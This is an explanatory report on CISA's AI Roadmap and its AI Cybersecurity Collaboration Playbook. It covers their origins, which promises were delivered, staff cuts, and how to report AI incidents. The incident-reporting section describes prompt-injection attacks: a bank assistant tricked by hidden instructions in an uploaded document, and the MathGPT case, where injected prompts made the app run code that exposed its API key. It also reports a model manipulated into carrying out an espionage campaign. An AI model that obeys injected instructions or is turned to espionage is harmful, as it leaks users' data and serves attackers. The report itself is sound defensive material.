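# CISA's AI Roadmap and AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, and their relation to Five Eyes guidance

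## The agencies involved and how the two documents came about

The Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence and the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook are AI security documents from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The Roadmap, which CISA (2023) published in November 2023 as the "2023–2024 CISA Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence", is the agency's plan for its own work and does not bind other organizations. CISA (2025) released the Playbook on January 14, 2025, and described it as "voluntary information-sharing processes" that companies and governments can adopt to tell each other about threats to AI systems.

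The Roadmap's success therefore depends on CISA doing what it promised, and the Playbook's on organizations using it when they have something to report. Neither document is a publication of the Five Eyes cyber agencies. These are the national cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and they also issue joint advice on AI security.

### CISA and its powers

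Congress established CISA in 2018, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Critical Infrastructure*. The agency's two main jobs are to defend the networks of the civilian federal government, which excludes the military and the intelligence agencies, and to coordinate the protection of critical infrastructure. This infrastructure includes power grids, water systems, hospitals, banks and other services whose failure would do serious harm, and private companies own much of it.

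CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but it does not regulate most companies. It can warn a bank or a power company about a threat, publish advice and offer help, but the company may decline all of it. Any binding rules for companies mostly come from industry regulators.

The Roadmap's wording reflects these limits. CISA promised to "assess and recommend" protections for critical infrastructure against AI threats. It also wrote that makers of AI systems "must follow secure by design principles", meaning that the maker of a product, rather than its customer, should be responsible for securing it. The Roadmap sets no penalty for makers that fail to follow these principles.

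### JCDC, the partnership behind the Playbook

CISA cannot compel most companies to report anything, so it depends on their cooperation. Its main channel for that cooperation is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a body within the agency through which companies and governments share threat information and plan defenses. CISA announced the JCDC's formation in August 2021, according to its fact sheet *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative*.

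JCDC's legal basis is section 1715 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021, the annual US defense policy law, which took effect on January 1, 2021. In that section, Congress created an "office for joint cyber planning" inside CISA, under a senior official whom CISA's director selects, but did not use the name JCDC. According to MeriTalk, CISA official Eric Goldstein connected the two when he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the agency was about to launch a "cyber defense collaboration effort" established by the defense act.

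The text, now in the U.S. Code under the heading *Joint cyber planning office*, gives the office the task of developing plans for cyber defense operations. These are coordinated actions to protect against an attack, detect it, respond to it and recover from it. The office has a central planning staff and representatives of six parts of the federal government:

- the Department of Homeland Security
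- US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force
- the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and also advises on cybersecurity
- the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)
- the Department of Justice
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence

The statute requires the office to regularly consult private entities, state and local governments, owners of critical information systems, and the centers through which many industries already pool threat information. The office must also develop its plans with relevant companies "to the greatest extent practicable". These provisions do not require companies to take part. A separate 2015 law, not this section, protects companies from being sued over information they share.

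CISA calls the companies partners, and Inside Cybersecurity listed the first nine. Three were large cloud providers (Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services), three were telecommunications carriers (Verizon, AT&T and Lumen), and three were security firms (Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and FireEye Mandiant). These companies see a great deal of hostile traffic on their own and their customers' networks, but none of them was mainly a builder of AI models. In the Roadmap, CISA set out to fill that gap by promising JCDC.AI, a group within JCDC that would deal with threats to AI systems and flaws in them.

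### The Five Eyes cyber agencies

"Five Eyes" is the usual name for an intelligence alliance that grew out of cooperation between the United States and Britain in the Second World War. Its members intercept foreign communications and share much of what they learn, nearly all of it in secret. The same five countries also have agencies that publish cybersecurity advice:

| Country | Agency | Parent body |
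|---|---|---|
| United States | CISA | Department of Homeland Security |
| United States | NSA | Department of Defense |
| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| Australia | Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (CCCS) | Communications Security Establishment |
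| New Zealand | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Government Communications Security Bureau |

The cybersecurity agencies overlap with the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the national cybersecurity center is part of the signals intelligence agency. The United States splits the work between the NSA, which belongs to the alliance's core, and CISA, a civilian agency that is not an intelligence service, so two American agencies often sign the same advice.

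The alliance's advice is separate from its intelligence. The advice is public and creates no legal duty in any of the five countries. When several agencies put their names and seals on one text, it is called co-sealed guidance. Following such guidance gives a company no access to the alliance's secrets, and sending a report to JCDC does not make a company part of an intelligence program. What a government agency may do with the report afterwards depends on the terms of sharing and on US law.

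### Three senses of "AI security"

People often use "AI security" to mean different things. CISA's Roadmap defines it as an umbrella term and identifies three categories.

Defenders can use AI to detect threats or to find weak points before an attacker does. CISA's web page *Artificial Intelligence* lists a pilot project in which the agency used AI to look for flaws in government software and repair them.

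**Securing AI systems** means protecting the AI itself from attack. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort medical scans, and an intruder tampers with its training data so that it misses a certain kind of tumor. The intruder doesn't need to touch the scanner or the patient records. The Roadmap calls this kind of deliberate manipulation adversarial machine learning, a term that also covers the theft of sensitive information about a model.

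**Defending against hostile use of AI** means protecting systems from attackers who use AI, even if those systems contain no AI themselves. For example, a criminal might use a chatbot to write convincing emails that trick a water company's staff into giving up their passwords.

An attack can fall into more than one category, for instance if someone uses AI to find a flaw in another company's AI system. The distinction still matters because the Roadmap covers all three categories, while the Playbook is mainly about the security of AI systems. The fake email to the water company would not count as an "AI cybersecurity incident" under the Playbook's definition merely because a chatbot wrote it.

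### From the executive order to the Playbook

The Roadmap followed soon after President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. The order set out eight principles for the federal government's approach to AI, the first being that AI "must be safe and secure". An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct federal agencies to act, but a later president can revoke it without Congress's approval.

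CISA released the Roadmap fifteen days later, on November 14. The press release, CISA's *DHS Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), presented it as part of the department's response to Biden's order, which directed DHS to protect US networks and critical infrastructure, among other tasks. According to the Roadmap, the plan combined actions that the order required with others that CISA had chosen itself, and it built on a general CISA strategy for 2023 to 2025. If the order were revoked, CISA would therefore lose one reason for the work, but not its authority to do it.

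JCDC.AI began its main project, a guide to handling AI incidents, with a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their response to an invented emergency without touching real systems. This first exercise took place on June 13, 2024, at a Microsoft facility in Reston, Virginia, and lasted four hours. CISA called it the federal government's first exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents and said more than 50 AI experts attended. OpenAI, NVIDIA and Scale AI took part, as did small AI security firms such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI. The FBI, the NSA and the Departments of Defense and Justice also sent people.

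Much of the discussion was about what counts as an AI incident. Clayton Romans, then JCDC's associate director, told CyberScoop that the system in jeopardy might be the AI itself or another system that an AI had created. He said that part of the job was "establishing the lexicon" with companies new to this kind of work. The same article, *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*, named four foreign observers, the cyber agencies of Australia, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Canada. All the Five Eyes countries were therefore represented at an early stage of the Playbook, though the foreign agencies were there to observe an American exercise and not to write a joint text.

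The second exercise took place in September 2024 at Scale AI, a San Francisco company that supplies data for training AI models. Participants worked through a simulated incident in financial services. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the session tested a draft of the Playbook and included critical infrastructure operators who were building AI into their own systems. Including them addressed a gap, since the people who make or protect AI models are not always the first to notice that a bank's model is malfunctioning.

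About 150 participants gave feedback across the two exercises, but it is harder to tell how well they handled the simulated incidents. CISA's announcement of the first exercise shows which companies attended, but it consists largely of praise from them and is poor evidence of their performance.

CISA had planned to publish the Playbook by the end of 2024 but released it two weeks late. The title changed from "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook" to "JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook". In its press release, CISA linked the Playbook to the Roadmap and to JCDC's priorities for 2024, and promised regular updates.

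### The revocation and the "ARCHIVE" stamp

On January 20, 2025, six days after the Playbook came out, Donald Trump returned to the presidency and revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110. Section 2(ggg) of the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it among the actions "hereby revoked". Trump repeated the point in a letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives on March 17. Congress printed the letter with the order as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

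The revocation did not by itself cancel anything agencies had already published. Three days later, the Trump White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) directed three presidential advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might hinder a new policy of "global AI dominance". Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as appropriate. The review covered the work in the Roadmap that Biden's order had required. It is less clear whether it covered the Playbook, because CISA had linked that document to both the Roadmap and JCDC's own priorities.

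CISA's website now holds a copy of the Roadmap with "ARCHIVE" stamped on its pages. The file path dates the copy to April 2025, but the copy doesn't explain the stamp. CISA may have withdrawn the plan because of the review, though no public document connects the two. Or it may have routinely archived a document whose title covered 2023 and 2024, a period that had ended. In September 2025, CISA still presented the Roadmap as current on its main AI page, stating that the agency "will implement" it. That fits routine archiving better than deliberate repudiation, but it may only mean that nobody had updated the page.

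Federal work on AI security has since continued under other documents. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes it as an instruction to protect federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security. In October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and infrastructure operators. That role is close to the one CISA outlined for JCDC.AI in 2023, but Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) found CISA "nowhere to be seen" in the project.

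Three weeks later CISA released its own strategy for the next four years, while still recovering from major cuts to its workforce (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). The strategy mentions AI only briefly, according to the energy-industry version of the article (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*), whereas in 2023 CISA had an agency-wide plan just for AI.

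## What the Roadmap promised and how to judge whether it was done

CISA kept several of the Roadmap's promises to hold exercises, test tools and publish advice. It is much harder to judge whether infrastructure became safer as a result, because the Roadmap set no targets for safety. The agency has lost about a third of its staff since early 2025.

The Roadmap groups 24 objectives under five "lines of effort." None has its own deadline, and some require very little. Objective 4.2, for example, only required CISA to attend interagency meetings about AI policy. The promises worth checking are those that name a product or an event, such as an inventory or a test.

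### Line of effort 1: using AI in CISA's own work

CISA promised to use AI responsibly in its own cyber defense work. Under Objective 1.1, this included creating a "profile" under the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A profile adapts the framework to one organization's uses and risks. CISA wanted one to help it develop security and privacy controls for AI.

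An audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, shows why CISA needed the Roadmap's commitments. *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* (2024) compared CISA's handling of one tool with 11 recommended practices. The tool detects personal information so that CISA does not share it unnecessarily. CISA had fully adopted four of the practices and had adopted five others to varying degrees. It had not documented where the tool's data came from or assessed whether the data were reliable. The audit began in September 2022, so it mostly describes CISA before the Roadmap. DHS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

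Objective 1.2 was to inventory CISA's AI uses. CISA now has a public web page for them, and DHS publishes a list for the whole department. The accuracy of these lists is less certain. DHS's first list, in 2022, had 21 entries. Two were for cybersecurity, and officials told GAO that one of those was not really AI. DHS acknowledged that it did not check whether entries were correctly described as AI.

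A later edition of the department's list had 158 active AI uses, up from 67 a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Department of Homeland Security reveals nearly 160 ways it's using AI*. The 2025 edition had 238, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), but 134 of those belonged to the two agencies that police the border and enforce immigration law. The totals do not show how many were CISA's. Some of the growth may come from better reporting, since the department's inspector general noted in February 2025 that DHS had initially left out 66 uses.

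Under objective 1.6, CISA was to explore using AI to find flaws in government software. CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection* summarizes a trial the agency ran from late 2023 to early 2024. The agency wanted to know whether products that use AI detect flaws more effectively than products that don't. It tested the products on federal partners' networks and in a controlled environment, and included only those available by the end of 2023.

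The results were lukewarm. AI worked best as an addition to existing tools. Analysts sometimes needed a lot of time to learn a new product and might gain almost nothing from it, and some products behaved unpredictably in ways that were hard to diagnose. The summary gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the gains were. CISA still kept its promise to test the tools and document the lessons, and the White House received the report on July 26, 2024.

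Those findings were soon out of date. By July 2026 CISA was scanning federal source code with Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, and the scans had already found multiple flaws, according to a Reuters story summarized in Tarre's *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* (2026). Two months earlier, CISA officials had said that AI automation was bringing its biggest gains in security operations, though CyberScoop's *CISA boasts AI automation improvements to threat analysis, mission support* (2026) reported that hurdles to adoption remained.

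### Line of effort 2: making AI systems secure

The Roadmap calls this line of effort "Assure AI systems" and uses "assure" in two senses. In AI research, assurance is a process for making sure a system is valid, trustworthy and fair to its users. Security engineers use the word to mean confidence that a system's safeguards enforce its security policy. A system could meet one definition and fail the other, so this goal is harder to judge than the Roadmap's concrete promises.

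Objective 2.3 concerns the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a piece of software. If someone discovers a flaw in a component, a hospital with an SBOM can quickly see whether it uses that component. CISA promised to check whether existing SBOM formats and tools covered AI software, in order to capture the full range of AI systems in use across the federal government.

Most of what followed was guidance, and it came late. In June 2025, a community-led project at CISA was still weeks away from finishing a report on six ways to apply SBOMs to AI, according to Livesay (2025), in *Community-led SBOM project identifying AI use cases enters final stages at CISA*. CISA and its partners in the Group of Seven (G7) released minimum contents for an AI SBOM in May 2026, according to WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* (2026). A general standard, CISA's *2026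 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), followed on July 29. It also applies to AI software, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*. These documents specify what an SBOM should contain, but they do not establish that the tools can produce one for an AI system, or which AI systems federal agencies are running.

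Objective 2.5 deals with flaws in AI systems themselves. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately, the maker gets time to fix it, and the details become public afterwards. AI can complicate this process. If a researcher finds a phrase that makes a bank's chatbot reveal customers' data, the fault might lie with the bank or with the company that built the underlying model, and fixing it might mean retraining the model. CISA promised to run an AI flaw through the disclosure process as a test, which could have exposed such problems before a real emergency.

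The same objective included guidance on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before an adversary does. CISA's main publication on the subject is *AI Red Teaming*, a blog post by two of its officials, Spring and Bawa, which argues that red teaming AI should be part of the established process for testing and evaluating software. *CISA urges use of traditional software evaluation framework for 'red-teaming' AI* (Baksh, 2024) dates the post to November 26, 2024, and quotes its advice to "avoid reinventing the wheel". The Roadmap had promised "strategic guidance", with particular attention to open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse, and a blog post is a limited form of such guidance.

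### Line of effort 3: protecting critical infrastructure

This line of effort is supposed to protect infrastructure from malicious use of AI, but its best-known result is JCDC.AI (Objective 3.1), whose exercises and Playbook deal mainly with attacks on AI systems. The Roadmap itself mixes the two problems by proposing exercises on "AI-enhanced attacks" as a way to protect AI systems from manipulation.

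CISA created JCDC.AI, as it had promised. Objective 3.2 of the Roadmap called for CISA to share information about AI-driven threats through JCDC.AI and other partnerships. The Playbook set out a process for sharing, but that doesn't show that useful warnings reached anyone.

Plans for another channel moved slowly. In 2025 the White House ordered the creation of a center for sharing information about AI security. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" about it but did not know when the center would be ready, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

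Objective 3.3 was to publish material on AI risks to infrastructure. DHS issued safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators in 2024. CISA lists them on its AI page, along with a DHS framework on who is responsible for what when infrastructure uses AI. CISA had also promised to determine the best method for assessing these risks, noting that each sector has its own needs. The guidelines are general, so operators still have to do much of that work themselves.

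### Lines of effort 4 and 5: partners and staff

Most of line of effort 4 is coordinating policy with DHS and other agencies, which outsiders can hardly check. The exception is objective 4.5, writing and co-sealing guidance with other agencies and countries, which CISA did several times.

Line of effort 5 was to recruit, train and keep people who understand AI. Lisa Einstein, who had helped write the Roadmap and led the 2024 trial, became the agency's first chief AI officer that August, according to Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024). She left in 2025. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA had still not replaced her by May 2026.

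### The record of delivery

The table covers the promises that are specific enough to check. "Not checked" means that CISA may or may not have kept the promise.

| Promise | Public evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework profile (1.1) | | Not checked |
| Inventory of AI uses (1.2) | Public page of CISA's uses; GAO found an error in the 2022 DHS list | Done, accuracy uncertain |
| Testing AI for finding flaws (1.6) | Trial in 2023–2024, report in July 2024 | Done |
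| Confirming that SBOM tools cover AI (2.3) | Guidance on contents in May and July 2026 | Partly done, late |
| Running an AI flaw through the disclosure process (2.5) | | Not checked |
| Red-teaming guidance (2.5) | Blog post, November 2024 | Partly done |
| Setting up JCDC.AI (3.1) | Two exercises in 2024, Playbook in January 2025 | Done |
| Sharing information on AI-driven threats (3.2) | A voluntary process, mainly for attacks on AI systems | Partly done |
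| Material on AI risks to infrastructure (3.3) | DHS guidelines, 2024 | Done |
| Co-sealed guidance (4.5) | Several joint publications | Done |
| Hiring and keeping AI experts (5.2) | Chief AI officer from August 2024; she left in 2025 | Partly done, then reversed |

### What the Roadmap's own measures can show

The Roadmap also proposed a way to measure success for each line of effort, but called the approach "notional", meaning provisional. None of the measures has a starting figure or a target.

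| Line of effort | What CISA proposed to measure |
|---|---|
| 1. Use AI responsibly | Increase in responsible uses of AI tools at CISA |
| 2. Assure AI systems | Increase in adherence to CISA's guidance |
| 3. Protect infrastructure | Number of publications and engagements that raise awareness of AI risks and how to manage them |
| 4. Work with partners | Share of AI guidance and policy documents written with other agencies or countries |
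| 5. Build expertise | Increase in AI expertise among staff |

The measure for line of effort 3 has the most obvious weakness, because it counts what CISA does and not what happens to infrastructure. If CISA issued 4 publications and held 20 meetings in one year, then issued 8 and held 40 in the next, its count would double from 24 to 48. Over the same period, the number of water utilities that let AI adjust their pumps might rise from 40 to 60, with only the same 10 having a tested way to return to manual control. The number without that protection would then rise from 30 to 50, leaving the water supply more exposed even though CISA's count had doubled.

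Nobody in this example has to manipulate the figures. CISA might even publish more because the danger is growing. A simple count also gives a short blog post the same weight as a detailed manual, and CISA's list of its main AI publications includes both.

That list also shows a problem with the measure for line of effort 4, because CISA could raise the share of joint work simply by publishing less on its own. CISA wrote three of the six items with foreign agencies, so the share is half, or two-thirds if the Playbook counts as joint work because other agencies took part in the exercises behind it.

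CISA wrote in the Roadmap that finding good measures of effectiveness, as opposed to measures of its own activity, was "challenging" and would take continuous refinement. It promised more specific measures in its annual operating plans. This defense is reasonable up to a point, because CISA may never learn of an attack that a utility blocks, the number of attacks depends partly on the attackers, and most companies don't have to report what happens to them. But the measure for line of effort 2, whether organizations follow the guidance, is closer to a measure of real effect. CISA could have estimated it with a voluntary survey, and could have done the same for infrastructure operators.

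### Staff and budget since 2025

Much of the Roadmap was ongoing work, such as sharing warnings and training staff, and it depended on people who have since left. Axios reported in May 2026 that CISA had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 through buyouts and budget cuts. President Trump's budget proposal for the following year would cut up to $707 million more and up to 766 full-time jobs, about a quarter of the remaining staff. Meanwhile, CISA's acting director told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" roles.

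Critics say the cuts have damaged the kind of cooperation the Roadmap was meant to build. An industry source told Axios that companies now find it harder to know who at CISA should receive threat information. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, said "starving" the agency put national security at risk. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described CISA as "in tatters" and said the administration had forced out nearly all the agency's senior career officials.

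The best-known explanation for the cuts is that Trump associates CISA with Chris Krebs, its former director, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Axios attributed this to an anonymous source familiar with Trump's thinking, and it is not an official justification. Some experts doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure even before the cuts, which makes it less certain that more staff would have meant more security.

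The administration says publicly that CISA can still do the job. Andersen, by then acting director, made that case in June 2026 after Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI security. He told a conference that anyone who searched the order for CISA's name would "see us all over" it, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The order directs CISA to issue guidance on defending civilian federal networks and gives it a part in getting AI security tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. According to the Brennan Center, CISA shares responsibility with the NSA and the Treasury for setting up classified tests of AI models.

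Andersen described the government's work as helping developers secure their models, using AI to defend networks, and helping businesses and states manage AI. These tasks overlap heavily with the Roadmap, so CISA still has much of its 2023 mission but fewer people to carry it out. More than a thousand have left, including key experts in AI security.

In August 2026, five Democrats on the House homeland security committee asked GAO to study CISA's workforce cuts, saying that Congress did not know enough about the changes (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*). Such a study could show whether the cuts fell on the teams carrying out the Roadmap, which the overall staff figures cannot show.

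### The White House task force and the question of a successor

The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the White House AI task force that Trump announced on October 4, 2026, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force had adopted its charter by the middle of the month, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

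In early November, CISA was still absent from public discussion of the task force, according to Geller (2026) in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*. Experts warned there that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency may be contributing privately, but operators used to dealing with it have no public sign of that.

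The task force has already discussed how to get critical industries to report AI-powered cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). Objective 3.2 of the Roadmap had given CISA a similar job.

Neither the task force nor Executive Order 14409 replaces the Roadmap as a plan for CISA itself. The agency's general strategy of October 2026 mentions AI only briefly, so it is not an equivalent replacement either, but CISA may have a separate AI plan.

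## How to share an AI incident under the Playbook

Any organization, even one outside JCDC, can use the Playbook to report an attack on an AI system or a flaw in one. Sending a report is fairly simple, but the 2015 Act's legal protection covers only certain kinds of information and expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again.

The main reason to report an incident is that many organizations may run the same model, so a bank's report could help a hospital. On the day CISA released the Playbook, Axios' *Codebook* (2025) noted that any company using an AI model in its own applications could be hacked if it didn't patch a newly discovered flaw.

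Reporting is voluntary. According to the fact sheet for CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), it does not override existing legal or regulatory obligations. For example, a bank that must notify its regulator of a break-in still has to do so.

### Deciding whether the event is in scope

The Playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, any system it enables or creates, or information stored on any of these systems. Because of the word "imminently", an attack can count as an incident before it has done any damage.

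Suppose a bank's AI assistant reads documents that customers upload. An attacker hides instructions in one of them, and the assistant reveals other people's account balances. The Playbook covers this incident because someone without authority made the system disclose confidential information.

If the same assistant invents an interest rate, with no attacker involved, and a customer loses money by relying on it, the incident is outside the Playbook's scope. CISA excludes AI safety, by which it means risks to human life, health, property or the environment, and tells organizations to handle such risks through their own procedures. It also excludes fairness and ethics, so the Playbook would not cover an assistant that gave worse advice to one ethnic group.

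The difference often depends on the cause, which may take weeks to find. If a model suddenly starts giving wrong answers, an intruder may have tampered with it, or its developer may have released a bad update. CISA therefore advises partners to share "early and often", and its checklist includes suspicious activity not yet confirmed as malicious.

Attacks carried out with AI are harder to classify. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated the company's model into carrying out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign. The campaign may not meet the Playbook's definition of an AI incident, but *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses it to argue for closer information sharing between AI companies and government.

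*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a NIST presentation, uses that definition for attacks on AI, such as model theft and tampering with training data. It puts misuse of AI in a separate category, such as when a state runs cyber operations through several accounts with an AI provider. The resulting break-ins at victims' companies would still be ordinary cyber incidents, and CISA accepts reports of those too.

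### Choosing a route

An organization can reach CISA in several ways, depending on what it knows and how sensitive the information is.

| What the organization has | Suitable route |
|---|---|
| An incident to report in detail | CISA's online incident portal |
| A flaw that is not yet public | CISA's vulnerability disclosure process |
| Early signs, partial findings or a wider trend | Email to JCDC |
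| Information it does not want others to trace to it | Unattributed sharing through CISA |

The web forms offer an encrypted channel. JCDC partners who use one should also email their JCDC representative so that the report doesn't sit unnoticed in a general queue. CISA wants people to send any little-known proof of concept (a demonstration that a flaw can be exploited) through the disclosure process rather than by ordinary email.

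With unattributed sharing, CISA passes on the information without naming the source, but the details may still reveal who sent it. For example, if only one hospital in a region uses a certain diagnostic model, a warning that names the model and the region also identifies the hospital.

### Setting limits on who can see the report

Checklist 1 in the Playbook covers how CISA may handle the information. The sender sets the limits with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of color labels that security teams worldwide use.

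| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in that organization and its clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Marking everything TLP:RED would protect the bank but prevent CISA from warning other banks. The bank could instead send a TLP:GREEN description of the attack and a separate TLP:AMBER+STRICT account of what happened to its customers.

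Within the limits of the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label, CISA may share the information with industry, federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and international partners. The TLP colors don't distinguish between these groups, so a company that accepts sharing with other companies but objects to sharing with foreign governments needs to state that separately. Because TLP is a convention rather than a law, a label does not by itself exempt a document from public records requests.

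### Describing the event

Checklist 2 covers the event itself. Much of it would be familiar to anyone who has handled a computer break-in: when it happened, how the attacker got in, which internet addresses were involved and who suffered harm. Several items are peculiar to AI:

- The model's name, version and source. Developers often update models, and an attack that works on one version may fail on the next.
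- The lifecycle phase, such as training or deployment. Removing the effects of tampered training data may require retraining the model, while a malicious prompt to a finished model may only call for a new filter.
- The adversarial prompt, meaning the input that made the model misbehave, together with the response. The response shows whether the attack worked.
- The outside systems that the model could reach. An assistant that can send emails or run code can do far more damage than one that only answers questions.
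- The attacker's techniques, preferably under their names in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. Common names help analysts see that two companies have suffered the same attack.

The sender should also state how confident it is in each finding and whether the information came from its own systems or from someone else. CISA accepts incomplete reports, so a company doesn't need to answer every question before it sends a warning.

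Conversation logs need particular care because users often type personal details into chatbots. The 2015 Act requires companies to remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. A company that sends CISA a full day of chats to show one malicious prompt could break that rule.

### The MathGPT example

The Playbook includes a completed form for a real case from January 2023 involving MathGPT, a public web app that answered math questions using OpenAI's language model GPT-3. GPT-3 turned each question into a short computer program, and the app then ran the program and displayed the result.

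Someone found that a carefully worded "question" could make the model write code unrelated to the math, which the app also ran. This is called prompt injection. The attack exposed the app's API key, which works like a password and would have let an outsider use GPT-3 at the app owner's expense. The same method could also make the app stop working. After the person disclosed the problem, the teams responsible for the app and its hosting platform blocked certain prompts and replaced the key.

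The case fits the form well:

| Subject | What happened in the MathGPT case |
|---|---|
| AI system | A public app using GPT-3 |
| Technique | Prompt injection that led the app to run unwanted code |
| Impact | Exposed API key; possible loss of service |
| Mitigation | Prompt filters and a new key |

The main danger came from the connection between the model and the rest of the app, which ran whatever code the model wrote. A report that described only the chatbot following a malicious instruction would have missed this. Other developers could check for that weakness even if they used a different model.

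Some fields in the completed form have the answer "Unknown/Not Willing to Share". This lets a company send a report without finishing its investigation or revealing trade secrets, but CISA can't tell from the answer whether the company lacks the information or is withholding it. CISA could ask the developer which version of a model the company was using if the company doesn't know, but may need to offer the company better protection if it knows and won't tell.

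The form also has no request for feedback, even though it contains questions for CISA. A real sender with questions should request a reply, and if it needs an answer before it can safely switch a system back on, it should say so.

### What CISA does with a report

CISA first checks whether the report is credible and combines it with other information. It removes details that identify victims and "enriches" the rest by adding context. For example, analysts might find that an internet address in the bank's report also appeared in an attack on an insurer.

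CISA then decides whether to warn likely victims, publish advice, share ways of detecting the attack, or work with companies to disrupt the attacker's infrastructure. It may do several of these at once. The sender's TLP label limits how widely CISA can pass on the details.

If routine sharing can't resolve the problem, CISA can move to enhanced coordination, in which the organizations involved have closer and more frequent contact. For example, if the flaw in the bank's assistant came from a model that hundreds of companies use, CISA might bring together the developer, the cloud provider and several customers to agree on a temporary defense and decide when to make the flaw public.

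### What the 2015 Act protects

A company that reports an attack may worry that customers will sue it, regulators will punish it or competitors will learn its secrets. The 2015 Act reduces these risks. Qualifying information is exempt from disclosure under public records laws, regulators can't use it for enforcement against the company, and sharing it doesn't waive legal privilege. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the Act also protects companies from antitrust liability for sharing it with each other.

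Protection from lawsuits depends partly on how a company shares the information. For information sent to the federal government, the protection applies to sharing through a process that DHS operates. CISA's fact sheet does not specify whether an email to JCDC counts as part of that process, so a company that relies on this protection should ask before sending anything.

The Act covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a "security vulnerability" or a method of getting around a security control. The Act defines a security vulnerability as a feature of hardware, software or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control.

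The MathGPT flaw fits this definition fairly easily, since it gave outsiders a way to obtain a secret key. If a company finds that its model becomes much less accurate when users write in Portuguese, other users of the model would want to know, but the problem doesn't obviously help anyone defeat a security control. The Act does cover unusual activity that appears to indicate a vulnerability, so a report of odd behavior has a stronger claim to protection if the sender can explain why it suspects a security problem.

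Distillation is a more contested case. It involves sending a model a very large number of questions and using the answers to train a competing model. The developer may regard this as theft, but each question may look like normal use. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer terms-of-service agreement, which could give a cautious lawyer another reason to hesitate. CNAS wants Congress to explicitly protect the sharing of signs of distillation, such as unusual patterns of questions.

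Michael Daniel, who co-wrote the CNAS article, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, and told Roll Call that the law would still benefit from an update (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Official guidance hasn't settled the matter. CISA says the Act covers AI information that meets the ordinary definitions, and CNAS found that the department's November 2025 guidance on the law did not mention AI.

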